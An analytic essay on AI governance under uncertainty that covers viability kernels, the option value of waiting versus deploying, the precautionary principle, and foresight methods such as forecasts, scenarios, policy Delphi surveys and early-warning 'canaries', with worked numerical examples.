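The numbers in this example are invented. A government starts to delegate its decisions to AI, and the delegated share, s, rises by 12 percentage points a year if nobody intervenes. Policy can slow the rise by u points a year:

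next year's s = s + 12 − u, where u is at most 20 − s/4.

The limit on u falls as s rises because fewer officials still know how to do the work. Everyone agrees that a share above 60 per cent would be unacceptable.

If this year's share is s, next year's share under full effort is 1.25s − 8. At 32 per cent, full effort slows the rise by 12 points, just enough to hold the share steady. Below 32 per cent the share can fall, but above it the share keeps rising whatever the government does. The viability kernel therefore runs from 0 to 32 per cent, although every share up to 60 per cent is acceptable.

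| Year | No policy | Full effort from year 2 | Full effort from year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 36% | 22% | 36% |
| 4 | 48% | 19.5% | 37% |
| 6 | 72% | 12.5% | 39.8% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 47.3% |
| 12 | 100% | 0% | 61.8% |

Without any policy, the share leaves the kernel in year 3 but does not pass 60 per cent until year 6, so a government that waits for visible harm acts three years too late. A government that starts in year 3 is also too late, but it may not realise this for a long time because its policy seems to work. The share rises by only one point in the first year and stays within the limit until year 12. A government that starts when the share is already 40 per cent has less time, because the share passes 60 per cent in the sixth year even with full effort.

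In year 2, slowing the rise by just 4 points would have kept the share inside the kernel, at 32 per cent. But the government would have needed full effort every year after that to keep it there. At 32 per cent, it can hold the share steady but never reduce it, so 32 lies in the kernel but outside the capture basin of a target such as 10 per cent. Heitzig and colleagues would not count 32 as manageable, because the smallest disturbance would push the share out of the kernel.

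In their terms, this government has no shelter, because without policy the share always rises. A share below 32 per cent is in a backwater, one from 32 to 60 per cent is in the sunny part of an abyss, and one above 60 per cent is in a trench.

The planning period also makes a large difference. Mathematicians often approximate a kernel by finding the states that can stay acceptable for a fixed number of years. Any starting share up to about 35 per cent can stay acceptable for ten years, and any share up to about 41 per cent can do so for five. A minister who looks only five years ahead would therefore consider 40 per cent safe, even though it cannot stay acceptable for ten.

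### How far the idea applies to AI

One objection is that there are no agreed equations for AI's effect on society. In the invented example, if the share rises by g points a year instead of 12, the kernel ends at 4 × (20 − g). The edge is at 40 per cent when g is 10 and at 24 per cent when g is 14. An error of two points in the growth rate therefore moves the point of no return by eight points, and no government has measured either the growth rate or its own power to slow it.

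One response is to plan for all the plausible equations at once. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines a *robust* kernel, the set of states from which a single strategy keeps an epidemic within limits in every scenario considered. Similarly, Alvarez and colleagues look for states of a lake that a group can maintain under every model its members believe in. In the delegation example, a government that thought g could be anything from 10 to 14 would have to treat 24 per cent as the edge.

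The drawback of this caution is that if the government also took seriously a growth rate above 20, the robust kernel would be empty, and the method would no longer show which states were safer than others. The method works best where people disagree within known bounds. For AI's broadest effects, such as the loss of human influence that some researchers call gradual disempowerment, people also dispute the bounds.

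The acceptable set is also a value judgement. Heitzig and colleagues concede that the real world is less black and white than their division into sun and dark, and that the boundaries will be somewhat vague. They suggest repeating the analysis with a less ambitious standard if the first result is hopeless. In the phosphorus model, raising the limit from 1.4 to 1.6 would change the result considerably, because at the lowest inflow a tipped lake settles at about 1.52, which would then be acceptable. In the delegation example, however, moving the limit from 60 to 70 per cent leaves the edge of the kernel at 32 per cent, because above that point the share never stops rising. People who disagree about how much delegation is too much could still agree on when control would be lost, unless some of them would accept full delegation.

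A kernel also depends on the list of available policies, which can grow. Alvarez and colleagues describe three ways to rescue a system that is outside its kernel: relax the limits, allow stronger measures or change how the system itself behaves. If the government in the example trained more officials and could slow the rise by 24 − s/4 points instead of 20 − s/4, the kernel would extend to 48 per cent, which would put a country at 40 per cent back inside it.

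A point of no return is relative to a given set of policies, and that set can shrink as well as grow, as it does in the example when experienced officials leave. Announcing a point of no return too confidently can do harm, because people who believe that nothing will work have no reason to look for something that might. Counting on a remedy that nobody has invented is equally rash.

Viability theory can handle several decision-makers, but Heitzig and colleagues' framework treats policy as something humanity does together. This may be its most serious gap for AI governance, because the companies and governments developing AI pursue different goals. An outcome that the United States and China could still prevent by agreement may already be impossible for either to prevent alone, and most other countries may never have been able to prevent it.

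### Checking a claim that the window is closing

People who warn that the window for governing AI is closing are claiming, in effect, that the world is near the edge of a viability kernel. Others can check the claim only if it specifies five things:

- the state to avoid, and how to measure it;
- the actor who is about to lose the power to avoid it;
- the policies that will stop working;
- the cost above which avoiding or reversing it counts as out of reach;
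- the date by which this will happen.

"We are losing control of government to AI" does not clearly specify what could not be reversed, after what date, by what means, at what cost or within what time. A hypothetical claim that specifies all five is that, after the end of 2029, no hiring or retraining programme costing less than a tenth of a tax authority's annual budget could bring the share of tax returns it assesses with AI below half within three years.

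Each year before 2029, the authority could ask staff to assess a sample of returns without AI and use the results to estimate what it would cost to take back half the work. A rising estimate would support the warning. If a similar authority reversed course cheaply in 2031, that would be strong evidence against the warning. If the authority could afford to reverse course but ministers refused, the claim about cost would be wrong, even though the AI share stayed just as high. Predicting that refusal would require evidence about ministers rather than budgets.

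Few warnings about AI can be this precise, and an imprecise warning may still be well founded. But people who set a deadline ask more of others than people who voice a worry, because they ask others to act before learning more. If the date passes and they set a new one, they should explain what changed. New policies or lower costs could justify a later date. If neither has changed, the original estimate was probably wrong.

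## Option value: when uncertainty favours acting and when it favours waiting

People who act early give up whatever they might have learned by waiting. Two papers from 1974 showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the value of that information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered natural land that nobody could restore once it was developed. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

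Henry proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if she does not mind risk, because she treats the choice as now or never. For example, she may be deciding whether to clear a forest for a road. If she keeps the forest and later learns that it is worth little, she can still build the road, but once she has built it, she can no longer act on learning that the forest was precious.

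*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines what Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value* as the value of holding back now when information will arrive before the next decision, minus the value of holding back when no information will arrive. The "quasi" separates it from an older "option value" that depends on people's dislike of risk. The argument for delay holds only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

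### A two-period example

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company deploy an AI system. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the system produces 10 units of benefit in each period it runs. It has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case running it in period 2 causes 70 units of harm.

If deployment is irrevocable, deploying now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 70 = 6. This is positive, so deploying now would pass a conventional analysis.

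Now suppose researchers will discover during period 1 whether the system is harmful. The government can wait and deploy the system only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is better, even though it gives up a period of benefits.

But perhaps nobody can discover the harm without deploying the system. In that case, a government that waits learns nothing about the harm by period 2. Deploying then would be worth 10 − 14 = −4, so the government would not deploy, and waiting is worth 0.

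Finally, suppose the government learns the truth after deployment but before the harm, and can then withdraw the system at a loss of 5. Deploying now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 17.

| | Researchers learn the truth without deployment | Only deployment reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment is irrevocable | Deploy now: 6. Wait: 8. **Wait** | Deploy now: 6. Wait: 0. **Deploy** |
| Withdrawal is possible for 5 | Deploy now: 17. Wait: 8. **Deploy** | Deploy now: 17. Wait: 0. **Deploy** |

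The uncertainty is the same in all four cases, so it cannot by itself determine whether to act or wait. That depends on whether the government can undo the deployment and where it gets its information.

In the top left case, the quasi-option value is 8 − 0 = 8, although waiting beats deploying by only 2. Fisher and Hanemann found that another economist had confused these two quantities and wrongly concluded that quasi-option value could be negative. If the system earned 15 in the first period instead of 10, deploying at once would be worth 11 and be the right choice, though the quasi-option value would still be 8. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, instead uses the term for the gain from waiting over the best immediate commitment, which is 2 in the original example.

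The probability of harm still matters in that case. If it is below one in six, even irrevocable deployment is better than waiting for the researchers. If it is above two in seven, irrevocable deployment is worse than never deploying. Between those figures, the project passes a conventional test, but the chance to learn makes it better to wait.

Withdrawal may also fail, for instance because users have kept copies. If it works with probability w, deploying now is worth 6 + 11w, which beats waiting for the researchers as long as w is above about 18 per cent. If the harm were 700 instead of 70, w would have to be above 93 per cent. A company's claim that it can always switch its system off therefore needs much better evidence when the possible harm is very large.

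### When policy is irreversible too

Deployment can be hard to reverse, and the economist Robert Pindyck pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) that policies can be irreversible too. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Such sunk costs favour delay, while lasting damage favours early action because preventing it brings what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit".

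In his numerical example, a policy costing $2 billion permanently ends emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2 per cent of the stock disappears naturally each year. If the damage per ton were sure to stay constant, the policy would be worth adopting if that damage exceeded $16 a year, and at $20 it would bring a net benefit of $0.5 billion.

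However, Pindyck assumes that the damage per ton drifts unpredictably, with a volatility of 20 per cent a year. The damage could fall after the government adopts the policy, and the government would then have wasted its money. The option of adopting the policy later is worth $0.78 billion, more than adopting it now, so the government should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton. Doubling the volatility would raise this threshold to about $60. If the pollutant disappeared half as fast, the threshold would fall to about $27, because each ton would do damage for longer.

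The example makes delay look better than it often is, because the damage grows smoothly, with no tipping point, and the government can never recover any of the $2 billion. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, reports that sunk costs and political inflexibility often influence the best policy more than irreversible damage does, but he then re-examines that result for damage with an avoidable tipping point.

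AI policies differ in how much of their cost is sunk. A rule that developers must report serious incidents costs little to introduce or repeal. A rule that forces them to rebuild their data centres would be more like Pindyck's smoke equipment, because the money could not be recovered. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* argues that regulation in general resembles an irreversible investment, since governments seldom repeal rules. That is a good reason to put an expiry date on an uncertain rule, but a weaker reason to have no rule, because companies and users also form habits and make investments that depend on there being none.

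*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for preserving flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that even in theory it can fail if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

### The case for gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to a technology that can spread through a whole economy, with generative AI as their main example. They ask how fast a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would let it spread, and they assume that:

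- the new technology's output grows faster than the old one's;
- it may have a hidden flaw that leads to a disaster at some unknown time;
- the damage is proportional to the technology's capability and, once the disaster happens, exceeds its benefits;
- some sectors that are using it when disaster strikes cannot switch back;
- people learn about the flaw simply as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

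A sector should adopt the technology once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × lifetime loss from being stuck with it,

where μ is the current probability that the flaw exists, λ is the yearly rate at which a flawed technology produces its disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Each quiet year makes the flaw less likely. If μ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and 3 per cent after 40. The least dangerous sectors adopt first, and others follow as confidence grows.

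With these figures, a one in two chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year in both cases.

It can make sense to adopt a better technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and most of a fast-growing technology's benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

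The effect takes time to appear. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, about 5 per cent of sectors should have adopted the faster-growing technology after 20 years, compared with 3 per cent for the slower-growing one. After 40 years, the figures are 30 per cent for the faster-growing technology and 78 per cent for the slower-growing one.

These numbers depend heavily on the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4 per cent a year. At that rate, a permanent loss that begins at 1 unit a year and grows at 2.6 per cent has a present value of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 units. If the loss grows at 3.8 per cent, its present value is 500 units, seven times as much. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the two values would be about 42 and 83, so the second is only twice the first. The direction of the result also depends on the assumption that damage exceeds benefits after a disaster.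 If damage does not exceed benefits, faster growth can favour faster adoption.

Private firms adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. The government could correct this by taxing each sector at a rate equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. A uniform tax is less useful because, although it delays every sector, those with the least to lose still adopt first, and they may be the most dangerous to others. Acemoglu and Lensman mention social media companies, which might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax high enough to stop them could also stop a hospital from using the same technology to read scans.

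A uniform tax can produce the best outcome only if the sectors that threaten society most also threaten their own firms most. If they don't, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaving the rest free to choose. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though the term usually means a supervised trial. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, some version of it always improves on doing nothing. But a government would need to know which sectors are most dangerous, which is much of what it is waiting to learn.

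### Learning by adopting

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to the assumption that people learn just by letting time pass. He calls that kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to be discovered.

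Suppose a system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 70 of harm in each. Unlike in the earlier example, the harm can begin at once. The expected value of the first period is 10 − 14 = −4, so a planner who could learn nothing would refuse the system. Now suppose full adoption in the first period reveals whether the system is harmful, and she can withdraw it without loss. She will keep it only if it is harmless, so the expected value of the second period is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Adopting the system is then worth −4 + 8 = 4 overall, because the expected gain from what she learns exceeds the expected loss in the first period.

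Gans compares adoption in the first period with what the planner would choose if she could not learn anything. He calls her optimistic if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, given what she knows today.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if she is optimistic, faster if she is pessimistic and the risk is not too high |
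| Lab learning | No change | Slower if she is optimistic, no change if she is pessimistic |

Gans reaches the same conclusion as Acemoglu and Lensman when he assumes that learning happens in the lab, adoption is irreversible and the planner is optimistic. So they disagree mainly about where learning happens and whether adoption can be reversed, which vary by harm. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may teach people something but say they left this out partly for simplicity.

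Environmental economists had the same dispute forty years earlier. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that some things can be learned only by going ahead, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. But they thought this was unusual for environmental harms, since a botanist, for example, can test rainforest plants for medicines without anyone felling the forest.

They also noticed that the value of acting depends heavily on how much development people need before they learn anything. In the two-period example with irrevocable deployment, the government could deploy the system to a tenth of its users as a pilot. If any use reveals whether the system is harmful, the pilot is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8, almost as much as waiting for the researchers. If the chance of detecting the harm is only as large as the share of users, a pilot that finds no harm lowers the probability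 of harm from 20 to about 18 per cent. That is still too high to justify expanding, so the pilot is worth only 0.6. Small trials are therefore good at finding harms to individual users but poor at finding harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses the system.

Chatbot flattery fits Gans's account because ordinary users noticed it in GPT-4o and OpenAI could withdraw the update in days. A model that helps people make biological weapons fits Acemoglu and Lensman's account better, because specialists can test for that ability before release and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

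The harder cases are harms that appear only in use and are difficult to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to roll back language models even after they clearly harmed learning. Laboratory tests can show whether a model solves a pupil's homework, but not how growing up with it affects pupils. A trial lasting several years, with the model in some schools but not others, would provide more evidence than a ban or a national rollout, as long as the schools using the model could still stop.

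Both models also have a single planner. If one country waits while others deploy, it can learn from their experience without taking the same risk, which strengthens its case for waiting. But waiting does not protect it from harms that cross borders.

### Choosing a direction before the harms are known

A government could also steer research towards a safer kind of AI instead of slowing AI down. Gans at first supported funding a variety of designs, so that an alternative would be ready if the leading one proved harmful. In a second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), he found that this is not always the best use of scientists.

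He imagines two competing designs, A and B, either of which may be harmful. People can find out only by using them. Suppose each successful round of research adds 10 units of value to a design, and a harmful design does 15 units of harm. After one successful round, a harmful design is worth −5 and nobody should use it. After two, it is worth 5.

Now suppose A has had one successful round and proved harmful, while B has had none. Another success with A would be worth 5. A first success with B would be worth 10 minus 15 times the probability that B is harmful. If that probability is above one in three, most of the scientists should keep working on A, which Gans calls "doubling down" on the harmful technology. If it is lower, most of them should switch to B.

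This depends on the harm staying the same size as the benefits grow. That may be true of a delivery robot, whose noise annoys the neighbours however many parcels it carries, but it would not be true of a system that finds weaknesses in software, because that ability helps attackers as well as defenders. When harm grows in proportion to capability, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, a second round of research makes a bad technology worse. Scientists and firms in Gans's main model can also switch designs freely, so the model leaves out the costs that make technological lock-in a problem.

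He concludes that making firms pay for the harm they cause often works better than banning a design in advance. A firm that expects to be liable has a reason to consider the size and probability of a possible harm, and can still use a design whose benefits are large enough. But no firm can pay for more damage than its assets and insurance will cover. Liability also requires someone to trace the harm to its source, which would be hard for a harm as diffuse as a decline in pupils' learning.

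### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers often state the case for early action as a *precautionary principle*. Under its weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off measures against a serious threat. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a version limited to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The weak form is easy to accept because hardly anyone demands certainty before acting on a danger. It rules out one bad argument for delay, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend or on which threats.

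Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, nobody should go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe. In the two-period example, this would forbid deployment even if the government could easily withdraw the system. The ban would never end if safety could be shown only through deployment.

Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including precaution, because precautions can also cause serious harm. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe may let patients who need it die. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they notice some risks much more readily than others, especially those from new things and those that recall a recent disaster.

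The charge of self-contradiction succeeds against the strong form of the precautionary principle as stated. Defenders can remove the contradiction by narrowing the principle so that it requires some evidence of danger before it applies and rules out precautions that carry an equally serious danger. But regulators then have to compare risks before they can use the principle, and many people hoped it would spare them that work.

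Sunstein supports some forms of precaution. For irreversible harms, he would have governments pay something to keep their options open, in the spirit of Arrow and Fisher. For catastrophes, he proposes a separate principle that regulators should take very large harms seriously even when they are unlikely, and count the social disruption that follows a disaster as well as the immediate losses. They may also pay for a margin of safety. A 20 per cent risk of losing 70 has an expected loss of 14, but a government might reasonably pay 20 to remove it, just as householders pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. Sunstein insists that regulators also count what the precaution costs and any catastrophe it might cause.

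### When nobody knows the probabilities

Nobody can measure the 20 per cent in these examples for an AI system unlike any before it. Acemoglu and Lensman got this figure from a survey of AI researchers about existential risk, doubling the median answer to allow for lesser disasters. They acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about such figures, so their 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than a timetable.

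A related weakness in their account of learning is that they assume people know how soon a hidden flaw would show itself. If a flaw would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster, 20 years without one would lower the probability of a flaw from 20 to 8 per cent. If it would take 100 years on average, the probability would fall only to 17 per cent. Someone who has no idea how long the harm would take to appear cannot say how reassuring those 20 years are.

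The government in the two-period example can sometimes choose without a precise estimate of the probability of harm. If it can reliably withdraw the system at a loss of 5 units, deploying now beats waiting by at least 5 units, however likely the harm is. If deployment is irrevocable, the government only needs to know whether the probability is above or below one in six to choose between deploying now and waiting for the researchers.

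When the probabilities can't be estimated, one rule is *maximin*, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst outcome is −50 for irrevocable deployment, 0 for waiting and 5 for deployment with reliable withdrawal. Although maximin is known as a cautious rule, here it would favour deploying a system that the government can reliably withdraw. Sunstein accepts that the rule can make sense for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that avoiding the worst case does not require giving up too much.

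Without that proviso, maximin would require giving up enormous benefits to avoid a barely conceivable disaster. It also gives no guidance if both courses could end equally badly. For example, delaying AI might delay the cure for a pandemic, but hurrying it might help someone start one.

Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest possible regret in the worst case. If the system is safe, a government that waited for the researchers has missed 10 units of benefit. If it is harmful, a government that deployed it irrevocably is 50 units worse off than if it had waited. The rule therefore favours waiting, but applying it still requires estimates of the benefits and harms, which may be as uncertain as the probabilities.

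The OECD chapter notes that waiting can also help people discover the probabilities themselves, but that delay gains nothing if their ignorance cannot be resolved. Such a delay does have no quasi-option value, but the claim goes too far because delay also postpones the harm. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* similarly argues that delay is better than acting now only if people expect to decide better later or expect the action to become more beneficial.

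A six-month pause on training new models would be worth much more if researchers had agreed beforehand which tests to run and which results would justify going ahead, and had the money and access to run them. Proposals for "radical optionality", under which governments would build their capacity to act later without committing to strict rules now, would also be worth more with such preparation. A government that put off a decision for five years and hired nobody to study the question would probably face the same choice again, with more people depending on the technology.

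## What foresight can and cannot supply

Calculating an option value requires estimates of what might happen, how likely it is and how soon anybody will know. Foresight includes several ways of thinking about these questions, but only one produces probabilities. Planners act on a claim nobody made when they mistake a vivid story for a prediction, or a panel's hopes for its expectations.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Decision it can support |
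|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A precise question with a date, past trends and judgement | A probability | Whether a measure is worth its cost |
| Scenario | Assumptions about a few large uncertainties | A coherent course that events could take | Whether a plan would survive that course |
| Policy Delphi | Experts' ratings and reasons, collected in rounds | A map of agreement and disagreement | Which proposals to develop, and which objections to expect |
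| Early-warning indicator | A theory of which developments precede others | A sign that a course has begun | When to start a measure prepared in advance |

### How forecasts have fared

Anyone can score a forecast once its date has passed. A common method is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

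Few long-range forecasts are precise enough to score this way. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Judges who assessed the list for Richard Albright in 2002 found that slightly under half had arrived on time. The success rate was about 80 per cent in computing and communications, the branch of technology that led to today's AI, and below half in every other field.

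More recent forecasters have underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, put the chance of this by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and AI experts put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the two groups' forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is the best possible score and 1 the worst.

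One surprise proves little, since an event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But across four questions about AI benchmarks, including this one, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts despite having better general forecasting records.

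*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published this detailed scenario of very rapid progress in April 2025. Early in 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on course. At that pace, a development that the scenario predicted in two years would take about three. The group was grading its own work, and the scenario's most dramatic claims concern later years, but few futurists publish any such grading.

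Surveys that ask experts when AI will reach some milestone are harder to use. Cremer and Whittlestone point out in *Artificial Canaries* (2021) that the questions are often ambiguous and the respondents have no training in forecasting. Readers also can't tell from an average date why the experts disagree or what would change their minds.

All these forecasts concern what machines can do. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that forecasts of what societies will do with technology have a poor record. Writers expected the internet to trap everyone in filter bubbles, targeted advertising to control people's behaviour, and synthetic media to wreck democratic elections. The effects turned out to be more complicated or much smaller. The writers had reasoned from what a technology could do to what it would do, leaving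 out the people and institutions in between. A minister with a perfect forecast of how well AI will assess tax returns in 2029 would still not know whether the courts will accept the assessments.

Some predictions also fail because people act on them. Lazar thinks discriminatory algorithms have done less damage than research suggested they might, because researchers exposed the problem early and developers responded. This is plausible, but the damage would also have fallen short of the warnings if the warnings had been exaggerated. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know which systems their owners changed or withdrew because of the research.

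### Building a set of scenarios

Scenario writers usually decline to give probabilities. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues published five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (July 2025) for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They range from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid take-off, and each has two endings.

The Centre for Future Generations has described the procedure in unusual detail. Its team listed 25 factors that could change an important policy decision and kept nine that were fairly independent. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded sets that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with comments from 20 experts who had no direct ties to industry.

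Ruling out a single pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations, so the reasons for each exclusion matter. The team left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse seemed more relevant to policy. Another rule excludes futures in which, without an international agreement, one developer is a year ahead of all its competitors while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Read literally, this rule also excludes futures in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, because they meet both conditions.

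These may be sensible ways to keep a report short, but they mean that nobody can estimate how likely something is by counting the scenarios that contain it. Agreement with *AI 2027* is also weak confirmation, because two of its authors were among the 20 experts and the team used its projections as an upper limit on computing power.

The scenarios are more useful for testing a plan. Suppose the EU is considering a permanent ban on releasing the most powerful models for public download. In one ending of the plateau scenario, a research collective breaks the safeguards on such a model, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them to attack companies and local governments. An early ban would have prevented serious harm. In the other ending, freely available models keep prices low and work in languages that large companies neglect. In a third story, "Big AI", restrictions on open models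 help a few firms gain control of the market. An official who has read all three would at least ask for a way to lift the ban and for competition rules to accompany it.

Scenarios also go out of date. In the plateau story, investment dries up and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. Coding agents did become routine in software teams by the middle of the year, as in the story, but there has been no such stall, and companies have kept increasing their spending on data centres. This is a reason to give the scenario's timing less weight, though it is not a failed forecast, because the centre never predicted a plateau. In Britain, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced a set that officials had written only three years earlier, because AI and geopolitics had changed so much. Both British sets assume no new policies, so that officials can add one and see what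 difference it makes.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has about a 33 per cent chance of happening. People tend to judge the more detailed story more likely. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its event was a special case of the first group's.

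Non-experts can write the stories too. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, analysed short stories by 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the EU about how generative AI might harm the news within five years. They offered a bonus for the most creative, specific and believable stories. Collecting such stories is a good way to find harms that specialists have missed, but these can't show whether harms would outweigh benefits, because the researchers asked for harms.

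### A policy Delphi on European AI governance

In an ordinary Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, usually until they approach a consensus. A *policy Delphi* uses rounds of questions to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues conducted one on European AI governance in 2024, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 experts and 29 took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, with 12 in both. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups.

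In the first round, 86 per cent of respondents considered robust global governance of AI by 2030 desirable, but only 28 per cent considered it likely. The 28 per cent is the share of respondents who ticked "likely" or "very likely", not the probability that it will happen. New ways for citizens to take part in EU decisions showed a similar gap between desirability and likelihood. Nobody wanted AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, but 81 per cent expected it to.

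In the second round, respondents assessed what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as the technology changes. Twelve of the 18 rated enough money and staff for enforcement as very important. Regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials the EU has promoted for this purpose, came last of six options, and a technology-neutral definition of AI received only moderate support. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a law's durability depends more on political commitment to enforcing it than on clever drafting. Two years later the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, which is some evidence for that conclusion.

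The panel was small and lopsided. Only one person from industry answered the second round, so it is unsurprising that 80 per cent of respondents opposed relying on self-regulation. The study also uses "consensus" loosely. It reports a high consensus that severe restrictions on larger models were "neutral to unlikely", but half of that group had chosen the neutral answer. The organisers gave participants only general findings from the first round, partly because newcomers were joining, so the experts had little chance to reconsider their answers in light of one another's reasons.

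A policymaker can still learn things from the comments that can't be learned from the probabilities. Several respondents praised citizen participation, yet the panel ranked it last when it had to set priorities. One respondent explained that citizens' views need a decision-making process to feed into. Someone who wants a citizens' panel on AI therefore needs to find such a process before arguing for the panel's merits.

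### Artificial canaries

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because the birds succumbed to poisonous gas before people noticed it. Cremer and Whittlestone propose looking for advances in AI that would give a similar warning of some larger change. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask experts which milestones lie on the way to the change.
2. Have them draw an arrow from each milestone to those it would help to bring about.
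3. Pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and the bottlenecks that block the way to later ones.

As an illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone looked for early signs of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for paid work. In earlier interviews, 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields had named what was holding machine learning back. Cremer and Whittlestone turned these limitations into milestones and drew the arrows between them themselves. They found three candidate "canaries", or early warning signs: abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and recombine, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things it cannot see, such as intentions.

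They present the method as a prototype for others to test. None of the three canaries in their example has a measurable threshold, so experts could argue for years over whether a model's memory is flexible enough to count. A rise in a measured quantity such as METR's time horizon is easy to see, but nobody knows which value would precede which change in society.

An indicator also has to leave time to respond. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that some advances might unlock the next ones too quickly to allow a response, and that a good map of milestones could help developers reach them sooner. They would rather tolerate false alarms than miss a warning. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. Suppose a major change follows in 10 cases out of 100, and the indicator appears in 9 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. Two-thirds of the alarms would then be false.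 That is good enough for convening a citizens' panel, one use they propose, but it would be a poor basis for closing down an industry.

### When an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised the basic reasoning that both enthusiasts and opponents of nanotechnology and human enhancement used to speculate about the future. They begin by saying that if some device becomes possible, certain consequences will follow. A few pages later they have dropped the "if" and treat the consequences as a problem that needs attention now.

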